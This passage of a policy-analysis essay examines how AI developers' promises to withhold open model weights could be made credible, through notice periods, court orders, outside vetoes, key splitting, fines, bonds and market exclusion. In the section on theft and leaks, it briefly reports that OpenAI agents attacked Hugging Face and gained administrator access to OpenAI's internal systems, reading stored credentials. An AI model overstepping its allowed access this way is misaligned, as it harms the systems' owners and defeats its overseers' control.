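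If everyone knows which round will be the last, cooperation may collapse much sooner. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a chain store that faces possible competitors in 20 markets, one after another. In the last market, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market instead of fighting. A fight in the 19th market therefore wouldn't discourage the 20th competitor, so the 19th expects no fight either. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first market. For an AI developer, the last round could be a planned sale of the company or a model so valuable that later ones hardly matter.

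This collapse is less certain in practice than in the textbook, because developers rarely know which round will be the last. The value of cooperation may also rise as models become more dangerous. If V in the example grew by 20 per cent per generation along with G, the developer would continue to keep its promise. Open models also lose their commercial lead within months, so a developer that resists releasing a model at first should find it easier to resist later.

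### Who gains most from openness in a race

Mladenovic and colleagues ask when a developer in a race would open its model. They assume that each developer cares only about how far it is ahead of or behind its best rival. Opening a model brings the developer some progress through outside contributions, such as bug fixes, but rivals can also learn from the model. The developer opens it only if its own progress exceeds the resulting improvement in its best rival's position.

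The following table illustrates this with invented numbers. Three developers start with closed models, and any of them would gain 6 points of progress by opening its model.

| Developer | Starting position | Help its open model would give each rival | Gap to best rival if closed | Gap if it alone opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 8 | +5 | +3 |
| Runner-up | 95 | 7 | −5 | −6 |
| Laggard | 70 | 1 | −30 | −25 |

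Only the laggard improves its position by opening its model, because the leader can learn little from the laggard's model. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers far behind have the strongest incentive to leave an arrangement in which everyone stays closed. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) takes a different approach and reaches a compatible result, that a company gains more by keeping its model closed when it has a larger lead over the available open models.

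This matches the market fairly well, since the strongest open models come from companies some months behind the frontier. But the race model leaves out profits, misuse and past promises. It also treats faster scientific progress as the social goal, so it can't be used to judge whether a laggard's decision to publish is good for the public. Mladenovic and colleagues leave the effect of public commitments to future work. Their result shows where the temptation to publish is likely to be strongest, but not whether a promise would overcome it.

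The incentives are most worrying when even laggards have dangerous models. Suppose the red line for hacking is a score of 60, the leader's model scores 80 and a laggard's scores 65. The leader would probably keep its model closed even without an agreement. The laggard's model also crosses the line, but the laggard has a good commercial reason to release it. An agreement among only the top few developers could therefore bind companies that would probably withhold their models anyway and leave out the laggard.

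### Meta's conditional statement

Meta was for years the best-known American supporter of open weights, but it never promised to publish everything. Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that if there were a qualitative change in what a model could do, and "we feel like it's not responsible to open source it, then we won't".

In November 2024, Kembery and Reed noted in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* that Meta had not explained how it would make such a decision. They wanted companies to commit in advance to specific evaluations and to the results that would count as significant, and to name who was accountable for the decision. Without these commitments, outsiders could not tell whether a qualitative change had occurred. Fortune (2025) described Zuckerberg's statement as "wiggle room" in his otherwise impassioned case for open source.

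Meta's later conduct was mixed. It kept Muse Spark, the first model from its new laboratory, closed. In August 2026 Zuckerberg published a manifesto for open-source AI (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). But Constantin reported that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, the company would not say whether it would publish the weights.

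On October 15, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reported that Meta said the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework. Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance.

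Muse Wonder may be the case Zuckerberg had in mind in 2024. But a company that wanted to protect a profitable product would have made the same choice, and the race model also predicts that a developer becomes less open as it approaches the lead. Zuckerberg has called it "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train more advanced models without releasing them, though he added that Meta does not open everything either, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

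The condition in Meta's promise depended on what the company felt was responsible, so almost any later decision would have been consistent with it. It would therefore be unfair to say that Meta broke the promise, and Meta gets little credit for keeping it.

### Broken, revised and untested promises

A developer breaks a promise to withhold a model if the agreed conditions apply and it releases the model anyway. If it changes the conditions, it revises the promise. The promise remains untested until a model meets the conditions. A company under pressure will often find it easier to revise a promise than to break it openly.

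Stelling and colleagues found some evidence of such revisions when they assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks. Some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without a clear justification. The companies may have had good reasons, since early thresholds were often crude, but outsiders could not easily tell without a record of what changed and why.

Many of the commitments were weak. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored only 51 per cent. For serious steps such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company can comply fully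 with such a framework and still publish the model. California can now fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, which also gives them a legal reason to keep the wording vague.

These scores measure companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. A company may be more careful than its framework requires, or may ignore even an excellent one. Much less public evidence exists about conduct, especially for promises to withhold weights, which developers have seldom had to sacrifice much to keep.

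| Commitment | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Meta would stop opening models after a qualitative change | It kept Muse Wonder closed but had published no test for such a change | Too vague to judge |
| Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks | It published them after 11 days | Missed target, but not a binding promise |
| OpenAI would keep certain safeguards on dangerous models | In 2025 it allowed itself to relax them if a rival released a comparable system without them | Revised |
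| Moonshot would publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27 | It did | Kept, but this was a promise to publish |
| DeepSeek would withhold models without an adequate safety margin | The policy dates from December 2026 | Untested |

None of these is a clear breach of a promise to withhold, but that is only mildly encouraging. Moonshot had commercial reasons to publish on time, so we can infer little from its timing about whether it would give up a valuable release.

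The timing of a revision is often more informative than its wording. A developer that raises a threshold before training a model may have learned more about the risk. But if its finished model has already crossed the threshold, other signatories should treat the change much like a breach, because the developer is making the choice its promise was supposed to prevent.

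## Arrangements that make early release harder

A developer's promise to withhold a model's weights can be more believable if the developer limits its own freedom to release them. Before the model is finished, it can give other people the power to stop a release, or it can make the weights physically harder to publish.

### Gaining credibility by giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator can gain from having fewer choices. *Commitment Tactics* quotes his example of union leaders who encourage their members to think they can get a pay rise of $2. If the leaders then settled for much less, they would lose control of the members or lose their jobs. The employer knows this and has little hope of persuading them to accept less.

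Customers and investors can press a developer's chief executive to publish a model, but the chief executive cannot agree to it alone if the release needs an outsider's approval.

Deleting the weights would be the most drastic way to give up the option of early release. It would also end hosted access and prevent release even if later tests cleared the model. Giving someone else control over release is usually better. The table shows several ways to do this and the easiest way to get out of each.

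| Arrangement | Who can stop a release | How the developer might escape | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | A court or regulator that acts in time | Publish without notice | A proposal for weights; OpenAI has one for changes to its structure |
| Court-enforced contract | A judge, at another party's request | Publish before the order arrives, or from another country | A proposal for weights |
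| Outside veto | Committee members independent of the developer | Keep them uninformed or replace them | OpenAI has a partly independent committee |
| Charter provision | Whoever must consent to a release or to a change in the charter | Amend the charter or read it loosely | OpenAI and Anthropic have provisions about their missions |
| Conditional pledge | Nobody, until enough rivals sign | Stay out, or publish before the pledge takes effect | A proposal |
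| Split key | Any three of five keyholders | Use another copy of the weights | A proposal |

### How much notice a court needs

A compulsory notice period would require a developer to tell a regulator or the other signatories some weeks before it publishes a particular model. The developer could still publish after the notice period, but others would have time to object.

Suppose a developer gives 60 days' notice on the day the evaluators circulate their threshold finding. Under the dispute timetable suggested earlier, the panel decides by day 42 and any appeal ends by day 55. If the panel finds the model above the threshold and the developer still plans to publish, another signatory has five days to go to court. In an emergency, a US federal court can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two, which would keep the weights private until a fuller hearing.

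A shorter notice period could also work if the agreement requires the developer to withhold the weights while a dispute continues, because a judge would then only need to confirm that a challenge was pending. A signatory that filed its challenge on day 10 would have almost three weeks to get an order under a 30-day notice period, but only one day if the period were eleven days, the time between Kimi K3's launch and the publication of its weights.

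A regulator can act faster if it already has the legal power. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic took effect immediately, although the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called the department's claim of jurisdiction over an AI model novel. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still work at the right chokepoints. With a notice period, the government would know when a model was about to pass through one.

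OpenAI already has a notice duty that could serve as a template. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. Such a corporation pledges to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the nonprofit to give the state 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control. A notice that lacks the required information does not count as filed, so the 21 days do not start. The state can also hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense.

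A release notice should also identify the model file by its digital fingerprint and expire after perhaps 90 days, and any change to the weights should restart the notice period. Otherwise, a developer could give notice of every model in January and publish whichever it liked in June, or improve a model after giving notice.

The US government has some early access to frontier models, but the arrangement is voluntary and would do little to make early release harder. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that American companies' open-weight models were exempt. If so, the arrangement leaves out the models that developers can't recall or switch off after release. The framework for this access was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

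### Asking a court to stop a release

US courts usually award money for a broken contract. To get an injunction, a court order to do or not do something, a party normally has to show that money would not repair the harm. Publishing dangerous weights is an unusually clear case of such harm, because payment cannot undo the release.

The contract should say who may sue and where. OpenAI and California chose the Superior Court in San Francisco for disputes under their memorandum, and both consented to its jurisdiction. An open-weight agreement could let the other signatories and the evaluators sue. A hospital that feared attacks but had not signed the contract probably could not.

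A judge in San Francisco could fine executives there for defying an order but would have little power over a company whose staff and servers were in Hangzhou. Each developer would therefore need to accept the jurisdiction of a court in its own country or agree to arbitration. Courts in most countries, including China and the United States, enforce foreign arbitration awards under the 1958 New York Convention, but they are less certain to enforce an arbitrator's emergency order than a final award.

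An American developer might also argue that the order violates its right to free speech. Whether that argument succeeds depends partly on whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026) considers this unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about a California bill, argues that weights almost never express anything, because no human writes or can read them. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, although it may protect the algorithms used to train and run them.

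If courts did treat weights as speech, a government ban on publishing them could be a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication. US courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional unless publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher discuss a rare case in which the government met this test, at least for a while. In 1979 a district court stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject. An order against one AI developer would likewise be useless once another developer had published a close substitute.

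A licensing scheme has a better chance than an outright ban. According to Mark and Scher, it would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify any refusal. That last requirement conflicts with the dispute rule suggested earlier, but a private agreement can put the burden of proof on the developer because the developer agreed to it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review before publication. A promise between companies differs from an intelligence officer's, but signing a contract would still make it harder for a developer to complain of censorship.

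### Who really holds a veto

A court acts only when someone brings a case. A committee with a veto can stop a release without going to court if it is independent and knows what the developer is doing.

OpenAI comes closest to having an outside veto. Its Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit, and the California memorandum lets the committee halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the nonprofit and the company is supposed to give the committee an effective right of approval. OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

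However, the committee is only partly outside the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Fortune (2025) reported that the other three members also sat on the OpenAI board. Under the terms listed in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, must be off the company's board within a year. OpenAI had not named the second director by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that criticised the restructuring.

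The committee does use its power. When Fortune asked Kolter in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, Kolter declined to answer. Kolter later testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested delays twice and its requests for more information had often held up other models. Kolter also said nobody had resisted. This is better evidence than most companies can offer, though the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

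A developer can get around a veto by telling the committee too little. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the warning signs before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The group also found no evidence of staff dedicated to helping the committee's part-time members. An agreement could address this by having evaluators report directly to the committee and by treating the committee's silence as a refusal, which would give the developer a reason to answer its questions.

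The power to appoint and dismiss the members of an oversight body matters as much as the body's power to block a release. DeepSeek fills its ethics committee from its own teams. At Anthropic, a separate trust elects most of the board, while the seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target.

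Governments could hold the veto instead, but the leading American developers disagree about this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) contrasts an OpenAI proposal, in which the evaluator cannot block a model, with an Anthropic proposal, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. For open weights, only the power to block a deployment would be of much use.

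### What a charter can hold in place

A chief executive can quickly change an ordinary company policy, but the company's charter, which sets out its purpose and who controls it, is harder to change. At OpenAI, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission, and the nonprofit must first give California 21 days' notice.

Charter provisions often allow directors to be careful but do not require it. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Twitter's 2022 sale to Musk. Twitter's directors might have distrusted Musk, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors refuse such an offer, but it does not require them to. The experts Ortutay interviewed also thought Anthropic had wide leeway in measuring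 whether it benefits society.

OpenAI's charter is stricter, requiring directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. Directors could still decide that publishing a powerful model served the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

A provision about weights should be more specific. For example, it could deny the company the power to publish any model that a panel had found above the red line, and require an outside body's consent to amend that rule. It would also have to cover subsidiaries and buyers of the company's assets, or the company could move the weights to another company with a different charter. Outsiders would also need a right to enforce the provision. Delaware's public benefit corporation law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake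 sue directors for neglecting the public benefit.

### Pledges that wait for rivals

A developer may be willing to withhold a model if its rivals do the same, but not to go first. A conditional pledge takes effect only when enough developers have signed.

Suppose there are five developers. Each signatory loses 10 units by withholding its model, but its restraint is worth 3 units to every developer, signatory or not.

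| Developers bound by the pledge | Result for each signatory | Result for each non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | None left |

No developer would want to sign an unconditional pledge alone. If the pledge takes effect only when four of the five developers have signed, signing is safe, because a developer gives up nothing until three others have joined. But once four have signed, the fifth does better by staying out. Requiring all five signatures removes that temptation, because the pledge never takes effect if anyone refuses. It also lets a single stubborn developer block the agreement.

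The parties should name the developers whose signatures count toward bringing the pledge into force. Otherwise, four companies with harmless models could bring it into force while the makers of the strongest open-weight models stayed out. Those makers may be in several countries, and NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warns that the risks will persist regardless of U.S. action unless other capable countries impose similar restrictions.

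A signatory could also rush to publish before the last developer signs. To prevent this, the notice period could apply to each developer from the day it signs, even though the duty to withhold would not begin until every developer had signed.

No group of developers has adopted such a pledge for open weights. The closest parallel is Anthropic's position on slowing frontier development. As Mowshowitz reads its securities filing, the company accepts embedded evaluators unilaterally but makes the other measures depend on the rest of the industry.

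### Splitting the key to the weights

A developer bound by any of these arrangements may still have a usable copy of the weights on its own machines, which it could upload anyway. Key splitting is meant to prevent this. The developer encrypts the weights, destroys every unencrypted copy, and has the key divided among several holders.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way to split a key into shares in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). His method uses a curve of the form y = s + ax + bx², where s is the key and a and b are random numbers. Each share is a point on the curve. Any three shares are enough to work out s, but two are not.

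Suppose the key is 12, a is 5 and b is 3. To keep the numbers within a fixed range, we divide each result by 31 and keep only the remainder. Each of five holders gets the value of the curve at a different point.

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (y) | 20 | 3 | 23 | 18 | 19 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by calculating 3 × 20 − 3 × 3 + 23, which is 74. Dividing by 31 leaves a remainder of 12, which is the key. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. Holders 1 and 2 alone get 51 plus an unknown number between 0 and 30, so every possible key is still equally likely. A real key might be one of 2<sup>256</sup> numbers, far too many to guess.

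The five holders could be the developer, a rival, a government institute, an independent evaluator and a university. If each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing to a release, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least three would wrongly agree would be about 0.9 per cent. If each also had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least three would wrongly refuse would be the same. Requiring all five shares would reduce the chance of a wrongful release to 0.001 per cent, but there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one holder would wrongly refuse and block the release.

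### Why the developer usually has another copy

Shamir's method protects the key, but the developer normally does not need the key because training leaves readable weights on its machines. The developer also saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, in case training crashes, and the last few may be almost as capable as the final version. It can promise to delete the readable weights and all checkpoints, but outsiders cannot easily prove that no copy remains.

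Hosted access creates the same difficulty. A model normally can't run on encrypted weights, so the machines serving it have to decrypt them first. If the developer controls those machines, it can copy the decrypted weights.

Key splitting therefore constrains the developer only if the model runs on hardware that the developer does not fully control. An independent company could run the model in its own data centre, letting the developer send requests but not download the weights. Another option is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data inside a protected area and proves to outsiders which program it is running. The keyholders would send their shares to the chip, so the developer would never see the whole key. Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken some of these protections, so the machines should not be in a building that the developer owns.

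The developer would also have to train the model there, or at least do the last and most important part of the training there. This would be expensive and awkward for a company used to adjusting its models every day. No leading developer is known to have given up control of its frontier weights in this way.

Splitting a key is more practical for copies the developer does not use. It could protect the weights sent to a foreign evaluator, or a reserve copy held for release after a closed period. For a reserve copy, it would also make eventual release more credible, because three of the holders could publish the model even if the developer changed its mind.

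### Theft, and leaks presented as theft

A developer that leaks its own weights can plausibly blame a thief, because unauthorized leaks do happen. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it publicly online.

AI agents make such claims even harder to judge, because a developer could now blame a leak on its own model and might be right. According to Not For Private Gain, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials.

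Good security makes a false claim of theft less believable. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that someone steals a developer's weights and a 5 per cent chance that the developer leaks them itself. After a leak, theft is twice as likely as a deliberate release. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 1 per cent, a deliberate release becomes five times as likely as theft. A developer that wanted to be able to blame a leak on theft might therefore neglect its security, so an agreement should treat poor security as a violation in its own right, before anything leaks.

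Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers protect their whole development environment against both insider and outside threats. Developers would describe their precautions publicly in general terms, give a government agency the details on request, and test their defences regularly. These are proposals for regulation, and an agreement on open weights could add more specific duties.

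Limiting the speed of outgoing connections makes a large model's weights slower to steal. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take about 21 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but more than 14 days at 10 megabits a second. A machine serving the model mostly sends out text, so a fairly slow connection is enough. A thief could copy different parts from many machines at once, so somebody also has to monitor the total data leaving all of them.

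The developer could also require two people to approve any copy, and mark each authorised copy with tiny, harmless changes to its weights so that investigators could trace a leak to its source. An outside body should receive the access records as the system creates them, because a developer could edit records it held itself. If weights then appeared online and the records for that week were missing, the panel should presume that the developer had published them deliberately, unless it could show otherwise.

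## Penalties for a release that cannot be undone

Notice periods, vetoes and split keys make early release harder, but a determined developer may still find a way to do it. A fine imposed afterward may pay for some of the damage, but people who misuse the model will still have it. A penalty therefore protects the public only if it deters the developer from releasing the model.

### How large a penalty has to be

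The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), treated offenders as people who compare what they expect to gain from an offence with what they expect to lose. If a breach brings a gain G, the chance of punishment is p and the penalty is F, the threat deters a developer that cares only about money when

p × F > G

If publishing a forbidden model would bring a developer $200 million, and the chance of being punished is 90 per cent, the penalty must exceed $200 million ÷ 0.9, or about $222 million, to deter publication.

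A 90 per cent chance may be optimistic. The punisher has to show that the developer was responsible, win the case and collect the money. If the chances of success are 90, 90 and 60 per cent, each given success at the previous step, the overall chance is 49 per cent and the penalty must exceed $412 million. Delay also weakens the threat. A developer that discounts future money by 15 per cent a year and expects to pay after four years would treat a $222 million fine like one of $127 million today.

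The developer's gain from a breach is the hardest figure to estimate, since much of it comes from adoption and the damage to rivals' sales. An agreement should use a high estimate, because a penalty that is slightly too low will not stop the developer from publishing, while one that is too high harms an honest developer only if a panel wrongly finds it in breach.

### What the existing fines would deter

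Three laws already let authorities fine AI developers. The table applies the 90 per cent chance to their maximum fines.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it could deter |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $0.9 million, then $2.7 million |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $0.9 million per violation |
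| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2.7 per cent of turnover or €13.5 million, whichever is higher |

The state fines are far too small to deter a $200 million breach. To fine a developer more than $222 million, California would have to prove 223 separate violations and secure the maximum penalty for each. The EU's fine could be large enough, but only for a developer with turnover above about $7.4 billion. A young company with turnover of $300 million could be fined little more than €15 million, the lowest level at which the EU caps the fine.

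Legislators had considered larger sums. SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. New York's limits were $10 million and $30 million until a 2026 amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the higher amounts would have been too low here. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, capped penalties at 10 per cent of computing costs for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Under that bill, a first penalty could have reached $222 million only if the model had cost at least $2.2 billion in computing.

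### Which duties the fines attach to

A developer can publish a dangerous model without breaking New York's or California's law. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets fines for missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the developer's own safety framework. California's list is nearly identical. The New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) requires the framework to describe how the developer sets thresholds and reduces catastrophic risks, but neither state tells developers which models to withhold. A promise to withhold a model is therefore enforceable under these laws only if the developer has put it in its framework.

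The developer can also change the framework, and both states give it 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. As the laws are worded, a developer could apparently weaken its threshold, publish the weights the next day and explain the change weeks later. It would still have to summarise its risk assessments by the time of release.

SB 53, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI laws, has another gap that matters for open weights. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. If a criminal gang downloaded a model and closely directed it in an attack on a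 hospital, the attack might therefore fall outside the definition, even if the model did most of the skilled work.

Before the amendment, New York law came much closer to imposing a duty to withhold a model. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a ban on deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The earlier penalty clause, in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), also let the attorney general seek an injunction. The present sections contain neither provision. For open weights, their removal probably mattered more than the cut in fines, because a court order can stop a release before it happens.

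The EU has more power over the release itself. The European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under its *Article 93*, and may fine a provider that ignores the request or refuses access for an evaluation under its *Article 101*. A recall would achieve little once people had downloaded the weights. But if a developer offered hosted access in Europe before releasing the weights, the Commission could ask it to keep them private. The Commission would have eleven days to do this if the closed period were as long as Kimi K3's.

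Article 93 also lets the Commission make some of a provider's commitments binding if the provider offers them while the two sides are discussing a systemic risk. A promise to withhold weights could plausibly qualify, which would make it legally binding without a new law.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks when they report violations to the attorney general. This helps prove violations, which fines alone cannot do. If a developer leaked its own weights and blamed a thief, such an employee might be the only person able to prove the developer did it.

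### When the developer cannot pay

A fine deters a developer only up to the amount it can lose. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful, and may take part in risky activities too often. If a developer has $100 million in assets and a 90 per cent chance of punishment, it expects to lose at most $90 million. It would still publish the model for a gain of $200 million, whether the official fine were $222 million or $222 billion.

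This problem is worst for developers with little money and a very good model. A company close to bankruptcy has even less to lose, and a successful release might save it. Such companies may also be exempt from the state fines, which apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A bond solves part of the problem. The developer gives money to an independent holder before finishing training and loses it if the panel finds a breach, so nobody has to pursue the developer through foreign courts. If this raises the chance of payment from 49 to 95 per cent, the required penalty falls from $412 million to about $211 million.

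The bond is expensive even for a developer that keeps its promise. If the money earns 4 per cent a year in the holder's account and the developer's own capital costs 12 per cent, a $211 million bond costs about $17 million a year. A bank or insurer could instead guarantee the payment for a fee, but would want to examine the developer's security and finances first. If nobody would guarantee a company's promise, the other signatories would find that out before relying on it.

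A model may also prove more valuable than anyone expected when the developer posted the bond. The agreement could require a larger bond within a week of a finding that the model is above the threshold. A developer that refused to pay would be in breach while its weights were still private, so the other signatories would have time to go to court.

The money from a forfeited bond should go to defenders, for example to pay for software repairs. If rivals received it, they would have a financial reason to accuse the developer.

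### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay people its model has harmed. Unlike a fixed fine, this payment rises with the damage, so in principle a developer has the strongest reason to withhold its most dangerous models.

A victim would struggle to prove that the model's release caused the harm. After a ransomware attack, for example, a hospital would have to identify the model the attackers used and show that they could not have managed with another. The developer could blame the criminals, or whoever removed the model's refusals. The RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue over violations and preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. Victims may still sue for ordinary negligence, but it is uncertain whether they would succeed.

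A developer's assets limit how much it can pay in damages, just as they limit how much it can pay in fines. Suppose a release has a 5 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million, but a developer worth $1 billion would expect to pay at most $50 million, even if every victim won in court.

Compulsory insurance could make more money available to victims. It also gives developers more reason to be careful if the insurer can see how careful they are. An insurer covering a loss of $1 billion would expect to pay $1 million a year if the annual chance of that loss were 0.1 per cent, and $10 million if it were 1 per cent. It could set its premium to match, or refuse to cover a release without better tests. If the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, insurance gives developers less reason to be careful, because a careless developer pays the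 same premium as a careful one and no longer fears the full loss.

Insurers have almost no claims history for setting premiums on AI catastrophes, and they would probably cap payouts. They also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing. Insurance therefore suits honest mistakes, such as releasing a model after tests missed a danger, better than deliberate breaches. After a deliberate breach, the insurer should pay the victims and then recover what it can from the developer.

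### Cutting off chips and cloud services

A developer needs computing power for its next model, so losing access to chips or rented data centres can hurt it more than a fine, and the harm doesn't depend on how much cash it has. A cloud company can also close an account within hours, whereas a court may take years to collect a fine. Cutting off chip sales takes longer to have an effect, because the developer keeps the chips it already has.

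The main American tools are sanctions, which can restrict Americans' dealings with a company, and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which mainly restricts exports to it. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both were "on the table" for Chinese companies that stole intellectual property by training on the outputs of American models. A White House official accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable in this way and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips through Thailand. A Moonshot executive had already denied the copying. The measures were still threats at the end of July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. The threats concerned how Moonshot had trained its model, so it could not have avoided them by withholding the weights.

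Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on the Entity List when it published GLM-5.3. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that NIST, the US standards agency, considers the model more capable at hacking than any other open-weight model yet released. The release shows that a company can produce a very capable model without full access to American technology. It doesn't show that a threat to penalize a company only if it releases a model would fail, because Z.ai was listed for other reasons and could not have got off the list by withholding GLM-5.3.

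Chip shortages may even encourage open release. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese developers struggle to serve users and train new models at the same time. Publishing the weights lets other people supply the chips needed to serve users. A chip penalty may therefore slow a developer's next model while also making it harder for the developer to offer hosted access, the obvious alternative to open release.

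### Excluding a developer from markets

The US House Homeland Security Committee and a select committee on China spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese-developed models. In November 2026, two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists this among the 12 recommendations in the report on the investigation.

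In October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems. Moolenaar's proposed No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban to every AI model from a "foreign adversary", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

These measures may be reasonable responses to spying or dependence on a rival state, but they penalize developers for their country of origin rather than for breaking a commitment. Suppose exclusion costs a Chinese developer $50 million. It loses that amount whether it withholds a dangerous model or publishes it, so the exclusion adds nothing to F in Becker's condition. An American developer that published an equally dangerous model would keep its federal customers. DeepSeek's December policy on withholding dangerous models would not restore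 its access to federal systems.

A rule tied to breach would exclude any developer the panel had found responsible, wherever it came from, for perhaps two years. New York has a mild conditional rule. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. That condition concerns paperwork, but a legislature could attach a similar one to withholding.

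Exclusion hurts a developer most when its customers are paying. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese open-weight models but have paid the developers nothing. If the two companies had to stop, the developers would lose influence and perhaps future business, but no current revenue from either company. DoorDash would face more immediate disruption. It could drop most of the models almost at once, but replacing one that is part of a larger system could take six months.

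Buyers may not know which model they are using. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. It would help enforce an exclusion for breaching an agreement just as well as one based on nationality.

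### Penalties for individuals

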